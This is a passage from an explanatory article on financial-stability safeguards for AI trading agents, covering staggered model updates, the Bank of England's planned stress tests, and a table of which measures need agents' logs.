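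Staggered updates limit how many firms receive a faulty version at once. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that models from different vendors may reach the same conclusion simultaneously, partly because developers update them at similar times. Suppose the dominant provider moves its twenty-eight bond managers to a new version in four weekly groups of seven. If the new version wrongly sold bonds after a central bank statement in the first week, the first group would sell only €420 million, which dealers could absorb.

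The flaw might not appear in time, though. Six or seven weeks usually pass between statements, so all four groups could be running the new version before a statement reveals the flaw. The provider would have to leave more time between groups or replay old statements on the new version first. Security fixes cannot wait that long. Breeden notes that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, but that a rushed fix can itself cause an outage.

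### The Bank of England's exercises

A multi-firm stress test can show how one firm's response affects the next. In the Bank's 2024 system-wide exercise, participants could change their strategies as conditions developed. A test for trading agents could work the same way. Each firm would run its agent on the same invented statement, the Bank would calculate how all the trades would affect prices, and the agents would then respond to the new prices. The test would not need logs, but comparing its results with logs would show whether agents behave the same way in real markets.

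The Bank has not yet committed to such a test. Its second system-wide exercise, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. According to Reuters, the Bank in April rejected the committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations.

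The scheduled exercises concern disruption rather than correlated decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) lists an industry simulation of a cloud outage in October 2026 and a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents involving advanced AI. The Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will also include advanced AI. These exercises may improve communication between authorities, which would help in any crisis, but they would not cover an agent that works normally and sells at the wrong moment.

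There is still some time to prepare. In a Bank and FCA survey published in October 2026, 46 per cent of firms answering the full questionnaire used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

### Which measures need logs

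| Measure | Can it work without agents' logs? | What logs would add |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Yes, it uses prices | The cause of the fall, while trading is paused |
| Automatic central bank facility | Yes, it uses prices | Evidence for setting the trigger |
| Varied risk rules | Yes, firms can report their settings | Proof that agents use those settings |
| Slower selling | Yes, as a rule for firms | Proof that agents follow it |
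| Limit on agents' combined trades | No, it needs frequent totals of agents' trades from many firms | Which models or rules caused the trades |
| Fallback model | Yes, for outages | Signs that the main model is giving bad answers |
| Staggered updates | Yes, the provider can arrange them | A chance to find a flaw before the next group updates |
| Multi-firm stress test | Yes, firms can run their agents on invented events | A check that agents behave the same way in real markets |

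Even the limit on combined trades needs only totals from each firm's order records, as long as the firm marks which orders came from agents. Full logs matter most for staggered updates, where a supervisor or provider may have weeks to compare the old version with the new one.
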